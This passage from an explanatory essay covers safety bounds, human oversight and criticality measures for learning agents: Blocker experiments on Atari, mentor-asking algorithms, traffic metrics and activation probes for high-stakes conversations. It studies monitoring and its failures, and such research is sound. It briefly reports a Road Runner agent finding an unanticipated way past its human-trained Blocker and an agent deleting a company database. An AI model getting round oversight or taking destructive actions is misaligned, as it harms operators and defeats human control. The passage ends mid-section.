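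Suppose the shop's agent can only issue refunds of up to 40 dollars, and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Another agent, by contrast, can also delete the database, which would cost three million dollars.

| | Refunds only | Refunds and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | $40 | $3 million |
| Damage before retraining catches up (ρ*k*) | $4,000 | $300 million |
| Bound over 1 million decisions | $4 million | $300 billion |
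| The same, per decision | $4 | $300,000 |
| Bound over 100 million decisions | $40 million | $3 trillion |
| The same, per decision | $0.40 | $30,000 |

For the refund agent, the bound becomes useful over time as it falls to 40 cents a decision. The bound also holds for the other agent, but it is useless there because the shop would go out of business long before the average improved. Even if the shop retrained that agent after every decision, the bound over a million decisions would be three billion dollars, and the first deletion would still cost three million. Removing the agent's permission to delete would bring ρ back down to 40 dollars.

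These are upper bounds, and the expected loss can be much lower. In the earlier example, the expected loss from deletions was only 30,000 dollars a month because a deletion was so unlikely. The low-stakes bound does not use that probability, which is an advantage when nobody knows it.

Buhl and colleagues apply the condition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They imagine it working for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sending back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre, erasing everything in it. Training continues throughout by debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and the reward depends on which one convinces a judge. To be cautious, they assume every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome.

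If a few errors are enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument fails. The developer can no longer rely on retraining to correct the agent in time, and needs evidence that its good behavior will continue outside training. The paper offers some early ideas for this case but calls it much harder to defend. According to the paper, no one can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, even for low stakes.

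### Harm in small pieces

Christiano warned that a situation can be very risky even if every individual decision is low-stakes. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still deteriorate piece by piece.

The bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that the training signal scores each decision correctly. If reviewers approve a harmful decision because they cannot see what is wrong with it, retraining will lead the system to make more decisions like it, and with a shorter delay it will make them sooner. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their proposal, since checking one claim at a time may miss errors that are harmful only in combination.

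*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power. Companies and states would replace people with cheaper or better machines in work, decision-making and even companionship, which would weaken the pressures that now keep institutions responsive to people. It concludes that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. If that is right, a low ρ for every decision shows that no single error will be ruinous, but it does not rule out a gradual loss of human influence.

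### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow every decision to carry some risk and ask how the risks combine. In each round an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs:

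μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even though each round looks very safe. To keep that chance at 99 per cent, the risk per round would have to be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 rounds, and about one in 100 million for a million rounds.

Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. It measures an algorithm by its regret, the gap between its performance and a reference policy's, and counts the algorithm as successful if the average regret per round approaches zero. An algorithm could run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, and a smaller risk per round over longer periods, and its average regret would keep falling. Yet its chance of surviving those 10,000 rounds would be less than one in 10⁴³. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the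 total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who demonstrates the action they would take. For the agent to become self-sufficient, the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help must also approach zero.

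This requires some way to carry a lesson from one situation to another. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization: if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as good for a similar input. In symbols,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and *L* sets how quickly advice loses its value with distance.

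### What a mentor can and cannot guarantee

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough to solve the general problem. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

The proof constructs an environment whose possible inputs are divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks far fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them.

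With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, a wrong guess never carries a risk of catastrophe above one in 20,000, and the average risk is one in 40,000. But the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Roughly, the class must not be so flexible that it can fit any pattern of answers. For some classes the inputs must also be reasonably spread out, so that an opponent cannot choose each one exactly. The algorithm then works as follows:

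1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and choose one at random according to the weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees.
3. In the other rounds, look for a similar past input for which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes. If there is none, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they bring both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question towards zero.

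The rates at which regret shrinks and the number of questions grows depend heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Over *T* rounds, regret shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the number of questions grows like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with one dimension would involve about 100,000 questions and an extra risk of catastrophe of about 1 per cent. With ten dimensions, which is surely fewer than a customer's message would need, the same formulas give roughly 720,000 questions and an extra risk of about 52 per cent.

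The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, because an agent that does nearly as well as a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which Christiano's model rules out for lack of time. A surgeon beside a surgical robot could answer in time, but nobody could have done so for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS unless the agent had stopped to ask.

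### Irreversible moves

The payoffs in this model cover only catastrophe, so an agent that did nothing useful could score perfectly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds an ordinary reward and lets the agent's actions permanently change which situations it can reach.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Ignoring either action could mean missing Heaven, and trying either could mean permanent Hell, so without further information the agent can only guess. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, because no action available there would do any better. The new definition compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each runs separately from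 the same starting point, so the mistake of entering Hell adds to the agent's regret in every later round.

The main step in the proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model, with total regret *R*, earns at most (*T* + 1) × *R* less reward than the mentor. Because *R* approaches zero as *T* grows, the average loss per round does too. The paper presents this as the first known proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with unlimited possible states, irreversible mistakes and no resets.

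They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way of telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has. It must observe everything relevant about its situation, and part of it takes a great deal of computation. The number of questions grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions and a million rounds, that is about 530,000. An initial set of recorded examples might reduce this considerably, because the agent would have less to learn from the mentor.

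Liaw and Plaut study a setting without a mentor. Their agent can either commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount, or abstain, which earns zero. They assume that the policy works well on familiar inputs and that its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The agent learns nothing when it abstains, so it has to commit sometimes.

They prove that caution is necessary, because an algorithm that always acts on the first input can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that an agent that only ever sees very unfamiliar inputs has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only where inputs are familiar enough and the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful, and its average regret approaches zero. The shop's agent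 could abstain by passing a customer to a clerk, but a car at motorway speed has no equally safe way to abstain.

### A human who blocks the agent

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a practical version of these ideas on Atari video games. A person watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed.

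Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. The person could prevent all of these by stepping in just before they happened. Many real catastrophes are harder to stop because the decisive mistake comes much earlier.

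Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At a constant rate of 0.0001, an agent would still have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

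An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed in a more worrying way. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

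Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong, the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could win. After long periods without a catastrophe, further training eroded what the agent had learned about avoiding one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers found evidence of this by measuring how often the Pong agent overseen by the Blocker attempted a catastrophe. Even after this agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choice.

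The human time needed is the time to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, they occur only about once in 100,000 observations, and the same calculation gives about 110 days. Collecting examples of rare failures therefore takes longer as the agent improves. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

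Later work has tried to use human attention more selectively. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, designed agents that learn to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as a robot arm pushing an object off a table, and request help only when they need it. The method in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) predicts when a human operator would take over from a real robot. On five tasks requiring dexterity, it raised the robot's unaided success rate by 15 to 30 percentage points over the strongest alternative and cut the training steps under operator control by up to 84 per cent. But each test used a single operator, and the predictor learns that person's habits, so a more cautious operator might have to recalibrate it.

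Some of this research now has a different goal from the Atari experiments. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module to decide when a robot needs correcting, based on a sustained lack of progress, which wastes time but is not necessarily dangerous. The system and its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also generate the corrections, and the successor keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

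## Measuring how much a single moment matters

In the Blocker experiment, a person judged every step of play, although most steps could not have led to a catastrophe. Supervision would take less human time if a program could pick out the few moments that need attention. Researchers have proposed measures to identify such moments for learned agents and for road traffic.

### Early measures for learned agents

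Many reinforcement-learning agents learn both a policy and an action value for each available action. The action value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

When all actions have nearly equal values, the choice between them hardly matters. In the video game Pong, an agent can put its paddle almost anywhere while the ball is moving away, but a wrong move can lose the point once the ball is close.

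Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, rate each situation from 0 to 1, using a human trainer's judgment or a rule of thumb. They compare the rating to a driving teacher's warning to watch out, which doesn't tell the pupil what to do. They link criticality to the variance of the action values, or how widely those values spread around their average. In their *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the simplest rule for Pong sets criticality to 0 while the ball moves away and 1 while it approaches. The aim was faster learning, not safety. In a small test with branching roads, a standard algorithm needed about 6,000 attempts to settle on the best route, and theirs needed about 1,000.

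Other researchers looked for measures they could compute directly from the agent. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tried two in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. The first was the entropy of the policy, which is low when the agent strongly prefers a few actions and high when it spreads its choices evenly. They treated low entropy as a sign of a critical state. The second was the difference between the best action value and the average one. They found this more reliable in practice, because a policy could exploit quirks of its environment to keep its entropy high.

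The entropy rule also depends on how the agent was trained. Huang's agents earned a bonus for acting randomly, so they learned to favor particular actions only where doing so earned more reward. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, relies on the opposite pattern. Its critical states have higher entropy, because several actions look plausible and the best one is hard to identify.

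Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the difference between the highest and lowest action values to select video clips of agents playing a Pac-Man game. People who watched these clips were better at choosing the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips. Amir and Amir warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of available actions. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the variance of the values of all actions, weighting each action equally.

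These measures can disagree even when every action value is correct. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 21 possible actions. In the first situation, the agent's chosen action earns 100 and each of the other 20 earns −100. In the second, the actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the agent again chooses the best.

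| Measure | One good action | Evenly spread actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 200 | 200 |
| Best minus average | about 190 | 100 |
| Variance | about 1,814 | about 3,667 |

A random action loses almost twice as much in the first situation as in the second. Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's gives both situations the same score, and variance wrongly ranks the second as more critical.

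### Measures without a reference

Researchers need a benchmark to find out which measure is right. Huang and colleagues used the judgments of 72 people, who were shown six positions in Pong and agreed that only two were critical. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in similar positions still wanted to take control in a critical one. Human experts may also disagree about harder tasks, and they couldn't judge millions of steps. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a language model, instructed to mark the moments in a simulated robot's movements when an action affects future reward. This takes less human effort, but the judgments still need checking.

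Another common test forces an agent to take bad actions at the moments with the highest scores and measures how far its total reward falls. This reveals false positives, since a bad action at a harmless moment barely lowers the reward, but it misses false negatives because dangerous moments with low scores are never tested. The scores are also hard to interpret, since an operator who learns that the gap between two action probabilities is 0.6 still does not know how many points, parcels or dollars a bad action could lose.

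### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues address both problems by defining criticality as a loss that a simulator can measure. The true criticality of moment *t* is

*c*(*t*, *n*; π) = E_π[*R*] − E_π′(*t*, *n*)[*R*].

Here π is the agent's normal policy. The altered policy π′ is the same except that it chooses *n* consecutive actions at random, starting at *t*, with every action equally likely. *R* is the total discounted reward from *t* onwards, and E is its average. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps after *t* by γ^*k*, where γ is slightly below one.

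Suppose an agent would collect 12 points on average from now on, but only 9 if its next four actions were random. Its true criticality for *n* = 4 is the difference, 3 points. For a single random action, true criticality is close to Huang's best-minus-average measure, but it uses rewards from actual play instead of the agent's own estimates.

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of random actions. With six actions and 16 random steps, there are about 2.8 trillion. Grushin and colleagues therefore take a sample:

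1. Run the agent normally until moment *t* and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue normally and add up its discounted reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take *n* random actions, let the agent resume, and add up the reward again.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions, then subtract the average result from the result of step 2.

They ran step 3 at least ten times for each estimate and stopped once they were 95 per cent confident that the average was within 0.2 reward units of the correct value.

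The runs do not have to continue to the end of the game. If the random actions change the reward by the same average amount at every later step, the share of their total effect that arrives after *h* steps is γ^*h*. To keep this share below a chosen error ε, the simulation needs a horizon of

*h* = ⌈log_γ ε⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 5 per cent, that is 299 steps. Grushin and colleagues allowed 1 per cent, which requires 459.

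Losses rarely arrive so evenly. The paper acknowledges this but responds that discounting makes anything beyond a long horizon count for little. That can be a drawback for safety. If the shop's agent made a mistake that destroyed the database 459 steps later, the three-million-dollar loss would count as just under 30,000 dollars. The paper considers removing the discount but rejects the idea because the agent learned to maximize discounted reward, so it would be unfair to judge it by another total. That is a reasonable way to judge an agent, but the discounted figure greatly understates what the shop would lose.

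### From a quick reading to a safety margin

True criticality takes far too long to measure while an agent is working. A proxy such as best minus worst takes almost no time to compute, but it may be wrong. Grushin and colleagues measure true criticality in advance to learn what each value of the proxy implies about it.

The researchers trained two agents on each of two Atari games, using the algorithms APE-X and A3C. For the APE-X agents, the proxy was the highest action value minus the lowest. The A3C agents produce action probabilities, so the proxy was the highest log probability minus the lowest.

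For each agent, they ran 1,000 games and studied one moment from each. At each moment, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half of the moments at random. Because the proxy is low at most moments, they chose the other half to cover its whole range. Collecting the data took about a week on one desktop computer.

The relationship between the proxy and true criticality was noisy, so a proxy reading could not predict the exact loss. The researchers instead estimated an upper bound for each reading that true criticality would stay below in 95 per cent of cases. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this bound stays within the user's chosen tolerance, provided the bounds for all smaller numbers they tested do too.

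The following bounds are invented, for a single proxy reading:

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent bound on the loss, in points | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The safety margin is eight actions for a user who can tolerate losing one point, and four for a user who can tolerate losing half a point. While the agent plays, the program only has to compute the proxy and look up the margin in a table.

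The researchers calculated the bounds from part of the data and tested them on 200 moments they had held back. The bounds held in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. A separate, rough calculation in the paper suggests that, with so little data, the real figure could be as much as ten percentage points below the intended 95 per cent.

Even a perfect 95 per cent bound allows one moment in 20 to be worse than the user's tolerance. That rate may be acceptable in a video game, but it is far too high for critical engineering systems. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a two-page paper by the same team, suggests that users worried about false negatives could demand 99 per cent, though a stricter bound needs more data. The researchers had already discarded the 5 per cent of moments with the highest proxy readings because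 the data there were too sparse, so the highest readings may have no calibrated margin. An operator could treat these as having a margin of zero.

### Pong and Beamrider

The Pong agents were nearly perfect, averaging between 20 and 21 points out of 21, but their proxies were less reliable. The A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations in the middle of its range. For the APE-X agent, 32 random actions sometimes reduced the score less than 16 did, apparently because the shorter run was more likely to disrupt its later play enough to lose a second point.

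In Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. The agents played at an intermediate level, and the relationship between the proxy and true criticality was smoother. For the A3C agent, one random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 random actions noticeably hurt its performance even when the proxy was as low as 1.

The researchers then ran 100 games of Beamrider with each agent and calculated the safety margin shortly before the ship's destruction. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, the average margins were:

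| Agent | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| A3C | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 9.2 |

For the A3C agent, 47 per cent of deaths came immediately after a proxy reading in the top 5 per cent, which Grushin and colleagues describe as the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22 per cent. If the proxy carried no information, each figure would be about 5 per cent, so it clearly carries some. But most deaths, 53 per cent for A3C and 78 per cent for APE-X, did not immediately follow such a reading.

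According to the paper, supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This is an inference, because nobody supervised an agent in these experiments, and the paper leaves a study with human operators to future work. Supervision might prevent fewer losses than this for several reasons.

One problem is that a person has little time to intervene. The 47 per cent refers to readings just before the ship's destruction. Four steps before the destruction, the APE-X agent's margin was barely below its average. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and researchers commonly let an agent choose an action once every four frames, so four steps last only about a quarter of a second. The Blocker researchers slowed their games down so that a person could intervene.

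If the decisive mistake came earlier, it may also be too late by then to save the ship. Even a supervisor who takes over in time needs to know a better action than the agent's.

False alarms would take up the supervisor's attention too. If each game lasted 2,000 steps, the top 5 per cent of readings would include about 100 steps per game. Over 100 games, the supervisor would have 10,000 flagged steps to check, of which 47 came immediately before a death. Flagged steps probably occur in clusters, so one look might cover several, but most of the supervisor's time would still go to moments when the ship would have survived anyway.

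Researchers could directly measure how many deaths the warnings prevent by having a person or a better agent take over at flagged moments in some games and equally often at random moments in others, then comparing the number of deaths.

### When random actions are the wrong test

The variance can be low even when one possible action would be disastrous. Spielberg and Azaria describe a car on a straight, empty road, where nearly everything the driver might do is harmless but one sharp turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall. They suggest weighting each action by how likely the agent is to take it, which makes criticality depend on the agent as well as the situation. In their example, a three-point shot in basketball is less critical for a novice who would probably miss than for a professional.

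The same problem would affect the shop's agent. Suppose it could issue any of 10,000 commands, one of which would delete the database and cost the shop three million dollars, while the rest would do no harm. A random command would then cost 300 dollars on average. A moment when every command would cost 300 dollars would get the same score, although only the first moment could ruin the shop.

Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the one its own policy rates worst. They rejected this because the policy may misjudge which actions are bad, and the test would then miss a disastrous action that the agent did not recognise. Random actions do not rely on the agent's knowledge. This is a good reason not to trust the agent's ranking, but another program could search for harmful actions without using that ranking.

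Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, use such a search for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. They train a second program, an adversary, to add small disturbances to the robot's movements and make it fail. A moment is critical if the worst disturbance within a fixed limit greatly increases the estimated chance of failure:

*C*(*s*) = max_δ *Q*(*s*, *a* + δ) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

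In this formula, *s* is the situation, *a* is the demonstrated action and δ is the disturbance. *Q* is an estimate of the outcome, and it rises as failure becomes more likely.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The new measure peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper was lining up with the handle but not yet touching it. A small error at that point could make the robot drop the hammer. The measures from Huang and Karino missed this phase and peaked later, while objects were in contact.

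The researchers then trained robots with extra weight on the moments each measure had marked as critical. This weighting should improve performance if the measure finds the moments where precision matters. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48.5 per cent with equal weights, 46.0 with Huang's measure, 49.2 with Karino's and 61.5 with the new one. The new measure did not help with inserting a peg, where the success rate was 26 per cent without it and 25 with it.

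A real robot arm's success rate rose from 56 to 76 per cent when stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent when hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, so the first improvement is just five more successes and could be due to chance.

These results show the measure is useful for training, but Ciftci and colleagues did not test it for deciding when to call for help. The measure would also miss the sharp turn on the straight road if the limit on disturbances excluded such a large movement. The right definition depends on whether an operator expects slightly inaccurate actions, completely wrong ones or deliberate sabotage.

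### Missing harms, bad policies and the need to rewind

True criticality includes only losses that appear in the reward. Grushin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can read the result in units that matter to them, such as points or hours of delay. But if the shop rewarded its agent only for closing conversations quickly, leaking a customer's address would not reduce its reward. The measured criticality would be zero, however many simulations the shop ran. Before relying on the measure, the shop would have to add a penalty to the reward for each harm it wanted to detect.

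True criticality can also understate how much a moment matters when the agent's policy is bad. If an agent is about to steer its ship into an enemy, replacing its actions with random ones cannot make the outcome much worse and may improve it. True criticality is then close to zero or negative, though a better pilot could save the ship.

Grushin and colleagues admit this problem but reply that the proxy usually remains high, because the agent has learned from many similar situations in which the choice mattered, even if it chooses badly in this one. The falling margins in Beamrider partly support this reply. But the warning then comes from a disagreement between the proxy and the definition it is supposed to predict, and it appears only if the agent has learned that such situations are important. An agent in an unfamiliar kind of danger may give no warning. Comparing random actions with the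 best possible policy would avoid this problem, but finding that policy may be impossible in practice. The paper lists the search for a better definition as future work.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. If the simulator cannot save its state but always responds identically to the same actions, researchers can replay the game from the beginning. If it can save its state but its responses vary, they can average several normal runs. The method does not work if the simulator can neither save its state nor respond identically each time. The shop cannot return a real customer to an earlier point in a conversation, which is one reason monitors for language models look for signs of danger in the conversation itself. The shop could use simulated customers, but Grushin and colleagues have not yet studied how accurate a safety margin remains when an agent moves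 from a simulator to the real world.

### Critical situations on the road

Traffic researchers have measured dangerous moments since the late 1960s, when General Motors popularized the study of near misses alongside accidents. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Unlike true criticality, this definition covers everyone involved and does not depend on how much one driver's choice matters. If a lorry is about to hit a stationary car from behind, the situation is critical even if the car's driver can do nothing.

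The best-known metric is time-to-collision. When one car follows another and both keep a constant speed, it is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. If the rear car travels at 30 metres per second, the front car at 20, and the gap is 40 metres, the time-to-collision is 40 ÷ 10 = 4 seconds. An automatic braking system can use this number to time its warnings to the driver.

If two cars travel one behind the other at 30 metres per second, five metres apart, the closing speed is zero and the time-to-collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes hard, the driver behind has almost no time to react. Another metric, time headway, reflects this danger because it measures how long the rear car needs to reach the front car's present position, which here is about 0.17 seconds.

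Crossings are also difficult, because a simple model that treats each car as a single point can miss a collision. Suppose two cars on different roads approach a crossing at 15 metres per second, and their front bumpers will reach it in 3.0 and 3.2 seconds. If the first car is 4.5 metres long, it needs 0.3 seconds to clear the crossing, so the second car would hit it. The simple model predicts no collision because the two points are never in the same place at the same time. Predictive encroachment time, the difference between the predicted arrival times, is 0.2 seconds, which is short enough to indicate danger.

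Time-to-collision also does not show how hard a driver must brake. If the front car keeps a constant speed, the rear car must slow down by at least

(*v*₁ − *v*₂)² ÷ 2*d*

to avoid a collision, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *d* is the gap. The brake threat number divides this by the strongest braking available. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

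The severity of a possible crash is a separate matter. Westhofen and colleagues reproduce a formula by Joksch that uses the sudden change in a car's speed during a collision to estimate the chance of a death. The table compares two cases of one car approaching another with the same time-to-collision, assuming cars of equal mass and, in the last row, no braking before impact.

| | Slower approach | Faster approach |
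|---|---|---|
| Gap | 40 m | 80 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Time-to-collision | 4 s | 4 s |
| Required braking | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Brake threat number, dry road (8 m/s² available) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Brake threat number, ice (2 m/s² available) | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Estimated chance that a collision is fatal | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 100 |

On ice, only the slower driver can still stop in time. If both crashed, the faster crash would be about 16 times as likely to kill someone.

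### Choosing a traffic metric

Westhofen and colleagues reviewed 43 metrics and concluded that the right one depends on the use. Time-to-collision suits emergency braking on a motorway and quick searches of recorded motorway traffic, although it will miss some critical scenes. They advise against relying on it alone at urban intersections.

A first search through a large set of recordings should miss few dangerous scenes, but it can return many false positives because later checks can remove them. One option is the worst-case version of time-to-collision, which considers all the movements each vehicle could make. A car's planning software needs more accurate warnings, early enough to act on them. A safety case needs results that a regulator can reproduce.

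The threshold matters as well as the metric. Time-to-brake measures how long a driver can wait before it is too late to brake. Westhofen and colleagues found one study that accepted braking as an emergency manoeuvre if at least 0.4 seconds remained, while others classified situations as critical at 1 second. The 0.4-second threshold might work for choosing a manoeuvre but would miss too many cases when searching for dangerous recordings.

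To show how to choose, they worked through an example in which engineers want to generate dangerous test cases for an automated car. The car turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The method has five steps:

1. List what the application requires of a metric.
2. Put the requirements in order of importance.
3. Assess every available metric against them.
4. Take the most important remaining requirement and discard the metrics that fail it.
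5. Repeat step 4 until no requirements remain, or relax them if no metric survives.

The first requirement removed three metrics designed for pedestrians or cyclists. The second removed metrics designed for cars following one another and eight that depend on a predicted collision, including time-to-collision and time-to-brake. The worst-case version of time-to-collision was removed later because it could not adequately separate harmless passes from close encounters. Fourteen metrics remained, including predictive encroachment time, required braking, the brake threat number and several estimates of collision probability. The researchers suggest combining some of them.

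Some of these choices are debatable. By its general definition, required braking is zero when the model of the cars' movement predicts no collision, so it can fail in the same way as time-to-collision, yet it stayed on the list. Westhofen and colleagues say they based many of their ratings on expert judgment because they could not find published evidence, and they call for studies with both simulated and real traffic to test those ratings.

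## Recognising high-stakes conversations with language models

Traffic metrics use distances and speeds. For a conversation, a developer instead has the text and the numbers that the language model computes while processing it.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a language model's activations to pick out conversations that deserve a closer look. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences.

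Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on how severe the consequences of a mistake could be, regardless of how likely the model is to make one. If a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a two-year-old can take, the conversation is high-stakes because a wrong dose could injure the child, even though the chatbot may well answer correctly. A filter for harmful requests should let this innocent question through, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct if the answer is right. A chatbot that gives the wrong release date for a film has made a mistake in a low-stakes conversation.

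### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the token and the text before it. McKenzie and colleagues monitored Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer.

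An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*).

If a token had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, the total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 and the score about 0.75. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until examples labelled high-stakes tend to score high and the rest low.

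A conversation has many tokens but needs a single score. The researchers tried six ways of getting one, all reading layer 31:

- average all the tokens;
- use only the last token;
- use the highest-scoring token;
- average every run of 40 neighbouring tokens and take the highest average;
- average all the tokens but give more weight to those with high scores (the "softmax" probe);
- learn a separate set of weights that determines how much each token counts (the "attention" probe).

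The three probes that averaged over the whole text did best, probably because the stakes often depend on context spread throughout it. The researchers used the attention probe for most of their later tests.

### Training and testing the probe

When the researchers simply asked the language model GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words. They switched to a procedure with three steps:

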